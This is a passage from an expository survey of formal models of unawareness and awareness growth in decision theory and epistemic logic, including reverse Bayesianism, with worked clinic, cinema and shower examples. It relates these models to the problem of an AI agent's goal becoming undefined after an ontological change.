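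This change blocks the proof. The owner is unaware of the innovation in all six states that can describe it, and he never knows that he is. In a standard model, the event "the owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" would contain every state, so he would have to know it. Here it contains only those six of the nine states, and he considers none of the six possible. He therefore does not know the event, even though he knows every tautology he can express. The model satisfies all three conditions while the owner remains unaware of the innovation.

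The owner's picture of the situation consists of the states in the lawsuit space and the empty space. It includes his correct belief that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit.

### Lists of what the agent is aware of

Fagin and Halpern's earlier approach keeps a single set of complete states and gives each state an awareness set, which contains the sentences the agent is aware of in that state. An agent implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and explicitly knows it if it is also in the awareness set. Two sentences can be true in exactly the same states while only one of them is in the awareness set, so event sufficiency fails and the impossibility theorem does not apply.

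The lists can contain anything. A list could include "A and B" but not "B and A", which might help to model how the order of search results affects what people notice. Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved in 2008 that if awareness depends only on which basic propositions an agent can conceive of, and agents know what they are aware of, then each approach can describe everything about knowledge and awareness that the other can.

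Models of unawareness differ in how easy they are to interpret. Suppose a firm's owner is unaware of an innovation and a potential buyer is unaware of a lawsuit. In an awareness-set model of this case, the owner implicitly knows that he is unaware of the innovation. Schipper compares this to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. The agents also could not use the model themselves, because seeing it would make the buyer aware of the lawsuit.

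Kubono and Tojo (2025) criticize the definition of explicit knowledge in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*. Suppose an innovation occurs in every state the owner considers possible, and innovations always raise the share price. The price then rises in all those states, and "the price will rise" is on his list, so by definition he explicitly knows it. But the reasoning that leads to this conclusion relies on the idea of an innovation, which he does not have.

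### A test based on choices

All these definitions concern what is in an agent's mind, but economists prefer definitions they can in principle check against choices. A referee of one paper on unawareness reported a "folk wisdom" that unawareness is often just another name for probability zero. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (2009, published in 2013), Schipper responds with a test based on choices. An event is null for an agent if the agent's choices never depend on what an act would lead to in that event. Schipper proves that, in a model with several state spaces, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null.

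His example is a buyer choosing between three contracts for a firm that may face a lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost, and under contract 2 the seller does. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. Suppose the lawsuit would cost $20 a share and the extra payment is $5. For a buyer with credence *p* in the lawsuit, contract 1 is worse than contract 2 by 20*p* dollars on average, and contract 3 is worse than contract 2 by 5(1 − *p*). A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3. A buyer who is certain of a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but rejects contract 1. No value of *p* makes both differences zero, so a buyer who is indifferent between all three has no credence in the lawsuit, not even zero.

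The test separates unawareness from assigning probability zero in theory, but it would be awkward to carry out because the contracts mention the lawsuit, so a buyer who reads them carefully becomes aware of it. Schipper imagines a buyer who misses the clause in many pages of legal documents, and an experimenter would have to rely on the same kind of oversight.

### Knowing that there may be something more

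KU introspection prevents an agent from knowing that it is unaware of the gene in particular, but still allows it to know that there may be something it is unaware of. Schipper illustrates this awareness of unawareness with a family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist. The doctor believes the specialist knows of diseases she herself has never heard of, although she could not name one.

Unawareness structures cannot represent an agent's thought that "there is a claim that I am unaware of". The owner's states are "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", and neither indicates that anything is missing. To express the thought, a logic needs the word "some", applied to claims that the agent cannot state. If "some claim" covered every sentence, it would cover the sentence in which it appears, and the definition of truth would be circular. Halpern and Rêgo therefore restrict it to sentences that do not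 contain "some" or "all". In their first version, from 2009, an agent still could not be unsure whether it was aware of everything. They solved this in 2013 by letting different states have different vocabularies, so that an agent can consider possible both a state with nothing missing and a state with something missing.

Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) uses this idea to describe how an agent becomes aware of something. The agent fills the gaps in its states with shadow propositions, which stand for claims it cannot yet formulate. When it becomes aware of a new claim, a transition rule replaces a shadow proposition with the real one. The agent discards states without enough shadow propositions to account for the discovery and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the agent had been certain that it was aware of everything, no states remain, and the rule does not constrain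 its new beliefs.

In one example, an agent watches someone behave oddly. It gives credence 0.8 to a state in which it is aware of everything and the person is irrational, 0.1 to a state in which it is unaware of something and the person is irrational, and 0.1 to a state in which it is unaware of something and the person is rational. When the agent becomes aware of something new, it rules out the first state, and its credence in each of the other two rises to 0.5. Its credence that the person is rational has gone from 0.1 to 0.5, although it has learned nothing about that person. This conflicts with reverse Bayesianism, the rule that awareness growth leaves the probability ratios of previously conceived possibilities unchanged.

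An agent can also assign a precise probability to encountering something new without being able to say what it would be. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for doing this, including one that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. After *T* observations, De Morgan's rule gives a probability of 1/(*T* + 1) that the next one will be of a new kind. After nine patients, the clinic's program would give a probability of 1/10 that the tenth will end up in a condition not seen in the first nine.

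### What these models leave out about goals

The knowledge models of Dekel and colleagues and of Heifetz and colleagues, Fagin and Halpern's awareness sets, and Halpern and Piermont's transition rules describe what an agent knows, believes or can conceive of, but contain no utilities to represent what it wants. Dekel and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the value of their suggested repair would depend on whether it could support a useful decision theory.

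Schipper's model of choice includes goals, giving the agent a separate set of preferences for each level of awareness and requiring each set to obey the usual axioms. Preferences may differ between levels, so an agent that becomes aware of the lawsuit may rank its options quite differently. The model allows this change but does not determine what the new preferences should be. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) goes further in one respect, by assigning a utility to outcomes that the agent cannot yet imagine.

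A projection could serve as a translation map in de Blanc's sense. Each richer state has exactly one poorer image, so the agent could give it the utility of that image, and its goal would never become undefined. But the agent would then be indifferent to everything it had just become aware of, which would often be wrong. For example, the conservationist would consider "the moth eats the cactus and the native plants" and "the moth eats the cactus" equally good, because the first projects to the second.

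Erasing the difference between two neighbouring cells reduces the corridor from five cells to four, but someone has to choose which two to merge. In an unawareness structure the modeller supplies the projections, whereas de Blanc's agent has to find its translation map by comparing the two models.

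## Expansion, refinement and reconceptualization

Whether an agent can translate its old goal depends on how its new model differs from its old one. The clinic's program might discover a gene, a third outcome, or a medical theory with no term for recovery, and each would affect its goal differently. Most writers on unawareness discuss only the first two kinds of change.

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate these with someone who is wondering whether to go to the cinema. The cinema shows one foreign film each evening. The film-goer expects it to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy, so they have four possibilities in mind. Then it occurs to them that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow, which matters because their French and German are poor. This is a refinement, in which each old possibility splits in two:

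| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| French, hard | hard French thriller | hard French comedy |
| French, easy | easy French thriller | easy French comedy |
| German, hard | hard German thriller | hard German comedy |
| German, easy | easy German thriller | easy German comedy |

In an expansion, the film-goer realizes instead that the film could be a drama. No old possibility splits, but "thriller or comedy" turns out not to cover every case:

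| | In French | In German |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | old possibility | old possibility |
| Comedy | old possibility | old possibility |
| Drama | new possibility | new possibility |

A refinement doesn't have to split every possibility. If all German dialogue were equally difficult, only the French films would split, leaving six possibilities instead of eight. Refinement and expansion can also happen together. A film-goer who thinks of dramas and difficulty at once ends up with twelve possibilities, eight made by splitting old ones and four that are new.

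Steele and Stefánsson make the distinction precise by describing each possibility in terms of the basic propositions that are true in it, which are simple claims without "and", "or" or "not". "French thriller" combines two basic propositions, so its length is two. Awareness grows purely by refinement if there are more possibilities than before and some have become longer, as when "French thriller" becomes "easy French thriller". It grows purely by expansion if there are more possibilities and none has become longer.

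In a reconceptualization, the new possibilities cut across the old ones. The film-goer might stop classifying films by genre and start classifying them as dark or light. Some comedies are dark and some thrillers are light, so "dark" is neither a part of "thriller" nor a larger category that contains it. If the film-goer added the moods to the genres instead of replacing them, that would only refine the old possibilities.

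Steele and Stefánsson's model can't represent this, because awareness growth in their sense only adds basic propositions. In their book, they acknowledge that people also drop possibilities. For example, someone who stops believing in homeopathy may no longer count it among the treatments for an illness. Steele and Stefánsson leave such cases for future work.

### States built from acts and outcomes

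Karni and Vierø derive expansion and refinement differently. As in the clinic example, each of their states assigns an outcome to every act the agent could perform, so *n* outcomes and *m* acts give *n*ᵐ states. At the clinic, a new outcome might be that the disease becomes dormant, and a new act might be to prescribe a third drug, C.

| | Drugs | Outcomes | States | What happens to the four old states |
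|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 2 | 2² = 4 | |
| New outcome | 2 | 3 | 3² = 9 | They stay as they are, and five others join them |
| New drug | 3 | 2 | 2³ = 8 | Each splits in two |

The second row adds the five states in which at least one drug makes the disease dormant. In the third row, the state "only A works" becomes an event containing two states, one in which drug C also works and one in which it doesn't.

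In this scheme, the gene matters only if it affects the acts or outcomes. If a test for the gene becomes available, the program can consider a third act, giving drug A to patients with the gene and drug B to everyone else. Three acts make eight states, but two of these are impossible, because the mixed treatment can't fail when both drugs work or succeed when neither does. Six states remain, because the gene splits "only A works" and "only B works" into two states each and doesn't split the other two.

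Karni and Vierø also describe a third kind of discovery, a new link between a known act and a known outcome. Suppose the program is certain that drug B never cures anyone. It can still conceive of "both drugs work" and "only B works", but it treats them as null events, with credence zero. Karni and Vierø call all four states the conceivable state space, and the two that the program considers possible the feasible state space. If a trial then shows that B cures some patients, the feasible space grows from two states to four, while the conceivable space stays the same. This isn't awareness growth, but ordinary conditioning can't handle it either.

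One of Karni and Vierø's examples comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. To keep ants out of the hospital beds, doctors stood the legs in bowls of water, where the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but not that one contributed to the other. The example doesn't quite fit Karni and Vierø's definition, in which an agent who is missing a link can conceive of it but believes it impossible. The doctors had presumably never thought of it. The theory can't separate these cases, because an agent who is aware of an act and an outcome is automatically aware of a state in which the act leads to the outcome.

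### Does the division hold up?

In his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Bradley uses a weather example to distinguish refinement from expansion. Someone expects tomorrow to be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If they also consider whether it will be humid, they refine the eight into sixteen. If they instead think of mist, they expand the eight to ten, assuming that misty weather is not a kind of cloudy weather.

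*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) shows how much depends on that assumption with the case of a guest in a flat who hears singing from the shower. The guest knows of two residents, the landlord and a tenant named Bob, and so treats "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" as equivalent. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. If the old possibilities were "landlord" and "tenant", this is a refinement, because "tenant" splits into "Bob" and "another tenant". If they were "landlord" and "Bob", it is an expansion. Mahtani expects such cases to be extremely common, because people often know of only one way in which something could come about.

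Steele and Stefánsson's test gives an answer here, but one that depends on the guest's vocabulary. If "landlord", "tenant" and "Bob" are all basic propositions for the guest, no possibility becomes longer, so awareness has grown by expansion. If the guest had thought only in terms of "landlord" and "tenant", then "tenant" would be replaced by "tenant, Bob" and "tenant, someone else", which are longer, so this would be a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson accept that their model depends on the agent's language, because they want to represent the world as the agent sees it.

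A more radical view is that all awareness growth is refinement. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues for this with the example of someone who receives a wrapped book and thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. According to de Canson, anyone who can consider "it is a novel or poems" must also be able to consider its negation, "it is something else". If the recipient then thinks of short stories, they split "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still". This looks like an expansion, but they have drawn a distinction within a category they already had, just as they would if they learned to tell prose poems from verse.

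Philosophers call a possibility such as "something else" a catch-all. Bradley and others object that nobody can sensibly assign it a probability, since nobody knows what it contains. De Canson replies that people often know enough to do so. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may well be something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can be confident that nobody has formulated the correct theory yet. People can also know a theory's name without understanding it. A layperson told that the leading theories are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "some other theory".

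Steele and Stefánsson object for a different reason. An agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to understand "all the other ways the world might be", and an agent with limited awareness lacks that grasp. They allow that an agent may suspect it has left something out, and in their book they use a more modest catch-all for such agents, but they don't think rationality requires everyone to have one. In their own model, awareness growth replaces the whole set of possibilities. Each possibility assigns "true" or "false" to every basic proposition, so adding "drama" to the list of propositions changes every possibility, including "French thriller", and strictly speaking the old and new sets have no members in common.

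Bradley's position is in between. De Canson describes it as a two-layer model, with a large set of possibilities that the modeller can conceive of and a smaller one for the agent. The agent's credences cover only the smaller set, which grows while the larger one stays fixed.

For a computer program, the dispute depends partly on how it stores information. If the clinic's program records only "yes" or "no" for whether a patient recovered, it files dormant cases under "no", and learning to recognize them is a refinement. If it instead has a separate detector for each of two conditions, it has no category for a case that triggers neither, which makes learning to recognize such cases an expansion. De Canson is persuasive about credences, but a catch-all is less useful for goals. A program that gives "something else" a credence of 0.1 still can't calculate an expected utility until it also assigns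 "something else" a utility. The distinction between expansion and refinement therefore still matters to an agent with a goal, whatever its credences are.

If awareness growth replaces every possibility, it is also unclear what makes a claim the same claim before and after. De Canson counts avoiding this question as an advantage of the refinement view, on which every old claim survives. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) treats it as a separate step, in which the agent settles which of its new propositions correspond to its old ones before assigning credences. Roussos recommends disturbing the agent's earlier reasoning about its possibilities as little as possible. In the flat, the guest would have to settle whether the old possibility of a singing tenant corresponds to "Bob" or to "a tenant". This is close to de Blanc's problem of finding the translation map φ,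 but Roussos leaves the matching to the agent's judgement, whereas de Blanc wanted a program to calculate it.

### Sorting the changes by translation map

None of these papers classifies changes of model by the translation map each one allows. The comparison below does this for the categories from the work on unawareness, using de Blanc's idea of a map from new states to old ones.

| Change | At the clinic | Map from new states to old | The old goal in the new model |
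|---|---|---|---|
| New link | Drug B turns out to cure some patients | None needed, because the states are the same | Applies everywhere |
| Refinement | Patients turn out to differ by a gene | Exact | Applies everywhere, but ignores the new distinction |
| Expansion | The disease can become dormant | Partial: exact for old states, missing for new ones | Silent about the new outcome |
| Reconceptualization | A better theory has no term for recovery | At best probabilistic | Applies only as an average, if at all |

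After a refinement, the map is a projection like those in unawareness structures. For example, it takes "easy French thriller" to "French thriller". The old goal stays defined, so a refinement does not by itself cause an ontological crisis. But the old goal can still mislead the agent, as the conservationist's would once she thought of the native plants.

After an expansion, the map has gaps because "French drama" belongs to no old possibility. At the clinic, five of the nine states have no old counterpart. In the one where both drugs make the disease dormant, the choice between them doesn't matter, so the gap is harmless. In the other four, the program has a utility for one drug's result but not the other's, so it can't compare them. How serious this is depends on how probable those four states are.

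After a reconceptualization, the map may have no exact values at all. Suppose the new theory classifies patients only by low or high inflammation. Doctors using the old terms would have classed as recovered 90% of the patients with low inflammation and 20% of those with high inflammation. A probabilistic map like de Blanc's would give low inflammation a utility of 0.9 and high inflammation 0.2. Unlike the 0.496 in the corridor, these numbers are frequencies that could be checked if doctors have assessed some patients in both ways. But if doctors can still assess patients in both ways, the program could keep "recovered" as a variable next to inflammation, and the change would be a refinement. The program needs the averages only if it has lost the old term or can no longer find out whether it applies.

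### From Newton to Einstein

Economists, philosophers and alignment researchers have all used the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's as an example, but they classify it in three different ways. Karni and Vierø treat it as the discovery of a new link between an act and an outcome that were both already conceivable. The act is shining a moving flashlight forward, and the outcome is that the light reaches a target at the usual 186,300 miles per second. Newton's mechanics ruled out this link because the flashlight's speed should have added to the light's.

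Steele and Stefánsson treat the introduction of special relativity as an expansion. Nineteenth-century physicists had considered various claims about the speed of light but never special relativity, so Einstein added to the theories they were aware of. Stuart Armstrong treats the same development as a change of ontology that can make an AI's goal unclear, as with an AI designed to maximize pleasure over time.

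The three classifications are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. Karni and Vierø's outcome is a measurement, and it keeps its meaning because both Newton's and Einstein's theories make predictions about measurements. The goal of Armstrong's AI refers to time itself, which works differently in the two theories. Someone who travels at 60% of the speed of light for ten years by the Earth's clocks ages eight years. Newton's physics has one elapsed time for the trip and Einstein's has two, so a map from the new model to the old one has to specify which one to use.

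At walking pace, the two clocks differ by about one part in 10¹⁷, so any choice will do. The map is almost exact in every situation the AI's designers are likely to have considered, and becomes ambiguous only at speeds they never considered. Karni and Vierø's theory cannot represent this problem, because it takes the list of outcomes as given and assumes that the agent knows what each one means.

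### Which ontological crises are refinements?

Wei Dai's robot collects coins until a prankster replaces the everyday objects in its world model with particles. This change seems to be a refinement. Nearly every arrangement of particles in the house either includes a coin on the floor or doesn't, so an almost exact map from particles to coins exists. The robot crashes because the prankster didn't supply that map. Even a refinement can therefore leave an agent without a usable goal, although in this case the robot or somebody else could find a correct translation of the old one.

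Wei Dai's worry about human values is different. Even a complete map from particles to persons would have gaps for copied people and group minds, as in an expansion. The map may not be exact even for ordinary people, because people dispute whether the facts about particles determine who is in pain.

Some supposed crises involve no growth in awareness. The believer who loses her faith is one example, and the agent that has to find a sister who doesn't exist may be another. If that agent had been certain that the sister existed, it has discovered that a null event is true.

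The corridor is harder to classify. The agent might think of the fifth cell as an addition, or as half of an old cell that has split in two. De Blanc's map is exact except for the middle cell, where it is probabilistic. In terms of actions and sensor readings, the discovery is just a new link between them. The agent could always describe walking three steps from the left end without seeing the right end, but its old model ruled this out.

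The change from classical to quantum physics, de Blanc's opening example, is not a refinement. A classical state gives every atom a definite position and velocity, which a quantum state in general does not, so there is no exact map from quantum states to classical ones. That is a problem for a goal defined by the movements of individual atoms. But quantum physics has its own definition of temperature, which agrees closely with the classical one for an ordinary room. If the designers had defined the goal by the room's temperature, the agent would have needed to map only that quantity, and a nearly exact map for it exists.

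## Reverse Bayesianism and what happens to beliefs

A change of model affects an agent's credences as well as its goals. When the clinic's program discovers that the disease can become dormant, its four states become nine. It had already spread all its credence over the four, so some of it has to move. Karni and Vierø proposed the best-known rule for moving it, reverse Bayesianism, under which the agent keeps the probability ratios between the states it already had in mind.

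Karni and Vierø derive this rule from axioms about preferences, much as Savage derived credences. In their theory, an act can assign each state a lottery over outcomes instead of a single outcome. The program must therefore be able to rank bets such as "a 50% chance of recovery if only drug A works, and no recovery otherwise", even though no real treatment works this way.

### The axioms

Five axioms apply to each awareness state separately and are standard in decision theory:

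- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- Archimedean axiom: no act is infinitely good or bad. If the agent prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, then *f* mixed with a small enough chance of *h* still beats *g*, and *h* mixed with a small enough chance of *f* still loses to it.
- Independence: mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
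- Monotonicity: if the agent considers an event possible, giving it a better lottery in that event makes the act better.
- Nontriviality: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

These axioms guarantee that in each awareness state the agent has one set of credences and maximizes expected utility. They don't connect one awareness state to the next. An agent could satisfy all five and still reverse its opinion of the two drugs as soon as it thought of dormancy. Three more axioms make the connection:

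- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over known outcomes as it did before. (The economists Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later proved that this follows from the other axioms.)
- Awareness consistency, for new outcomes: if two acts give the same result in every new state, the agent's preference between them depends only on the old states and is the same as before.
- Projection consistency, for new acts: each old state has now become an event that contains several finer states. If two acts differ only in two such events, the agent ranks them as it ranked the acts that differed in the same way in the two old states.

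Like Savage's sure-thing principle, the two consistency axioms require the agent to ignore the states in which two acts do equally well. The rule about ratios follows from these axioms.

### From preferences to ratios

Before the program thinks of dormancy, its credence is 0.2 in "only A works" and 0.1 in "only B works". One bet gives the patient a 50% chance of recovery if only A works, and another guarantees recovery if only B works. Neither leads to recovery otherwise. Each has an expected utility of 0.1, so the program is indifferent between them. Thinking of dormancy adds five new states, and the patient doesn't recover under either bet in any of them. Awareness consistency requires the program to stay indifferent, so "only A works" must still be twice as probable as "only B works".

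The same argument works for every pair of old states that the agent considered possible, and it yields the theorem:

P_new(*s*) / P_new(*s*′) = P_old(*s*) / P_old(*s*′)

In an expansion, each old state therefore loses the same fraction of its credence to the new states. If the five new states together receive 0.28, each old state keeps 72%, so credences of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.288, 0.144, 0.072 and 0.216.

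In a refinement, each old state's credence is divided among the finer states that replace it. When drug C becomes available, "only A works" splits according to whether C works too, and the credences of the two parts must add up to 0.2. The program therefore still prefers A to B after a new drug is discovered. The theorem also covers new links, such as the discovery that drug B sometimes works. In that case, each state the program had considered possible loses the same fraction of its credence, which moves to states the program had ruled out.

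Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because ordinary conditioning undoes its update. Suppose the program with nine states learned that neither drug can make the disease dormant. Conditioning would remove the five new states and rescale the rest, restoring the original probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 exactly.

### What the rule leaves open

If the clinic has only drug A, its only states are recovery and non-recovery, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The odds of recovery to non-recovery must stay 3:2. If dormancy receives a credence of 0.2, the remaining 0.8 divides into 0.48 for recovery and 0.32 for non-recovery. But the rule doesn't determine dormancy's credence, and would also allow 0.01 or 0.9.

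Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, since it specifies how to revise prior credences but not which ones to start with. The comparison is fair, but the gap matters more for reverse Bayesianism, because a Bayesian with a fixed model chooses starting credences only once, while a reverse Bayesian has to supply new numbers after every discovery.

With two drugs, the rule determines even less. It fixes the ratios between the probabilities of the four old states but not how the remaining probability is divided among the five new ones, so the odds for drug A don't have to stay 3:2. Suppose the old states keep a total probability of 0.72 and drug A has a 0.2 chance of causing dormancy. If the other 0.08 all goes to the state in which A cures and B causes dormancy, drug A has a 0.512 chance of curing and a 0.288 chance of failing, so the odds become 16:9. The program might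 even switch drugs. If the new states' total probability of 0.28 all went to the one in which A causes dormancy and B cures, B would be the better choice unless dormancy was at least about three quarters as good as recovery.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, narrow the choice with an extra assumption. Under act independence, what one act leads to gives no information about what another would lead to. The agent then needs only the probability of the new outcome under each act. If dormancy has a probability of 0.2 under drug A and 0.1 under drug B, their formulas give all nine states:

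| | B cures | B fails | B causes dormancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cures | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| A fails | 0.072 | 0.216 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| A causes dormancy | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1 |

The odds for drug A are 3:2 again. However, the assumption as Chakravarty and colleagues state it is too strong for the clinic example. If the two drugs' results had been fully independent, "both drugs work" would have had a credence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism preserves that correlation in the old states, so no update could satisfy both it and the assumption. But the formulas require only that whether one drug causes dormancy is independent of what the other drug does, and the table meets that condition.

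Even this weaker condition often fails. Chakravarty and colleagues point out that catching HIV from shared needles and catching it from unprotected sex are related, because both depend on how common the virus is. In such cases the agent also needs to know the correlation. Suppose drug C works for half of all patients. If this is independent of the other drugs, the state in which all three work gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the correlation between "C works" and "A and B both work" is 0.5, it gets

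0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.32.

In 2018, the economists Chambers and Hayashi criticized the theory because it makes no definite prediction about choices between real acts, as opposed to hypothetical bets, after someone discovers a new outcome. For example, it doesn't definitely predict whether the clinic will switch to drug B. Schipper replies that the criticism applies to how Karni and Vierø construct states, not to reverse Bayesianism itself.

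### New theories in science

Philosophers of science arrived at almost the same rule from a problem that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. If a scientist has divided all her credence among the known theories when somebody proposes a new one, conditioning can't give the new theory any credence. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn responded in 2016 with "open-minded Bayesianism". De Heide's *Bayesian learning* (2021) describes several versions of it.

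In the silent version, the scientist's credences are all conditional on the truth being among the theories she knows. If she has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two theories and decides to give a new theory 0.25, she multiplies the old credences by 0.75 to get 0.45 and 0.3. This is reverse Bayesianism applied to theories.

In the vocal version, she reserves a credence τ for a catch-all, "some theory nobody has formulated yet". The two known theories have credences of 0.6(1 − τ) and 0.4(1 − τ). A new theory's credence comes out of τ, and the other two credences don't change. But τ has no numerical value, so every calculation contains an unknown. De Heide adds that it is unclear whether such a τ can even limit how much credence a new theory receives.

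Both versions lose a guarantee that ordinary Bayesians have. An agent whose list of hypotheses contains the true one will almost certainly come to predict as well as that hypothesis does, given enough data. De Heide shows that this can fail if new hypotheses keep arriving that fit past data too closely. Suppose a fair coin is tossed ten times, and then someone proposes that this exact sequence was bound to occur and that the next toss will be heads. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, whereas the fair-coin hypothesis gives it 1/1024. Even if the new hypothesis starts with a prior of only 0.01, conditioning on the ten tosses raises it to 0.91. The next tosses may refute it, but by then someone could have proposed another. In De Heide's remedy, the agent treats a new hypothesis as having assigned past observations the same probability that the agent did, so the hypothesis in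 this example stays at 0.01 until the next toss.

Richard Bradley defends a more general version, which extends the conservative idea behind conditioning. The agent's new credence in an old claim, conditional on the old possibilities, should equal its old credence in that claim. Steele and Stefánsson call this condition Awareness Rigidity. At the clinic, the new credence in recovery, conditional on the patient either recovering or not recovering in the old sense, is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, as before.

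The rule about ratios cannot apply to every pair of claims. If the ratio between a claim and its negation had to stay the same, both credences, which sum to 1, would also have to stay the same, and no new possibility could lower either. So in the clinic example, "does not recover" has to be a condition of its own. If it only meant "anything other than recovery", the credence in recovery would stay at 0.6, and the 0.4 would be divided between the new possibility and the other ways of not recovering.

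### The singer in the shower

Mahtani's example of a guest in a flat shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose the guest thinks the landlord and Bob are equally likely to be the one singing. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, "a tenant is singing" also has a credence of 1/2. Then the guest thinks of a possible second tenant. If the ratios of "landlord" to "Bob" and of "landlord" to "a tenant" both stay 1:1, then "Bob" and "a tenant" must still be equally probable. This leaves zero credence that the second tenant is singing, even though the guest now considers such a tenant a real possibility.

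The guest has to give up one of the ratios. If they keep "landlord" and "Bob" equally likely, they can assign a credence of 1/3 each to the landlord, Bob and the second tenant. If they keep "landlord" and "a tenant" equally likely, they can assign 1/2 to the landlord and 1/4 to each tenant. The rule doesn't determine which ratio to keep. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani concludes that the answer depends on the attitudes the guest was already disposed to have towards claims that had not yet occurred to them.

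Roussos replies that the case doesn't refute the rule, because the trouble arises at the earlier step of matching new claims to old ones. Once the guest has decided whether the old alternative to "landlord" was "Bob" or "a tenant", there is only one ratio to preserve, so the contradiction disappears. But much of what the rule seemed to determine now depends on that decision.

With de Canson's catch-alls, the guest would have had some credence in "somebody else is singing" from the start, and the second tenant would get a share of it. The guest would never have had equal credences in "a tenant" and "Bob". This removes the paradox, but only for guests who had set aside some credence for people they had not thought of.

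### Discoveries that are also evidence

Steele and Stefánsson raise a different objection. Thinking of something new can bear on the old possibilities, and the ratios between their probabilities should then change. In one of their examples, someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a best friend's house, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party.

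The example has no numbers, but suppose the credences were 0.8 for an affair, 0.1 for a warm friendship and 0.1 for mere acquaintance. Now suppose the party gets a credence of 0.5, and that if there is a party, the two are warm friends. If the old explanations keep their ratios, the credence in an affair falls to 0.4, and the credence in a warm friendship rises to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The ratio between an affair and a warm friendship has changed from 8:1 to 8:11, which seems reasonable.

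This is an expansion, because planning a party is a new reason for the visit. It is consistent with Karni and Vierø's theorem, which concerns complete states. If each state specifies both the relationship and the reason for the visit, the three old states keep their ratio of 8:1:1. Only "they are warm friends" becomes more likely relative to the other claims, because it is now true in an additional state. The odds for drug A can shift for the same reason. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible for complete and mutually exclusive states, but object to extending it to claims in general. Awareness Rigidity also holds in this example, and they leave open whether a rational agent could ever violate it in an expansion.

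Their counterexample by refinement also conflicts with the theorem's requirement that an old state's credence stay within that state. The film-goer associates easy dialogue with thrillers and knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, but has not thought about how hard the film's dialogue might be. Suppose thrillers and comedies seem equally likely at first. Once the film-goer thinks of difficulty, they are 90% sure that the film will be easy to follow, and they expect 70% of easy films and 30% of hard ones to be thrillers. Their credence in a thriller should now be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, but Reverse Bayesianism and Awareness Rigidity both require it to stay at 0.5.

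Steele and Stefánsson consider three ways to defend the rule:

- The film-goer should have expected a thriller all along, and is only correcting careless reasoning. They answer that the film-goer lacked a concept needed for the inference, so this was not carelessness.
- "The film is a thriller" is a different claim before and after, so no ratio between old claims has changed. They answer that this makes the rule true by making it say very little.
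- The film-goer first thinks of difficulty, which leaves the ratios alone, and then learns something further, which changes them. They answer that there is no further event from which the film-goer could learn.

The third defence is the strongest, especially for the example from the history of physics. Special relativity changed physicists' confidence in various claims about the speed of light, but Steele and Stefánsson themselves attribute this to accepting the theory as well as becoming aware of it, and acceptance presumably depended on evidence. In the cinema example, the film-goer gets no new evidence. One can still describe the change in two steps, but a film-goer who stopped after the first would be ignoring things they already believed. Even if the rule describes the first step correctly, it doesn't determine what the film-goer should believe after thinking the matter through.

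The same could happen with the clinic's gene. Suppose the program already has reason to believe that the gene is rare among its patients, and that carriers are the only patients for whom drug A works and drug B fails. Becoming aware of the gene should then lower the program's credence in "only A works", and possibly its preference for A. Steele and Stefánsson suggest keeping reverse Bayesianism as a description of cases where the discovery is irrelevant to the claims being compared.

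A better argument for reverse Bayesianism might be adapted from the arguments for conditioning. Pettigrew, in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, examines whether those arguments, which appeal to accuracy or to good decisions, also work for awareness growth. They all support conditioning on new evidence, but they support different rules for new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains an agent's response to awareness growth much less than its response to evidence.

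### Discoveries that rule out old states

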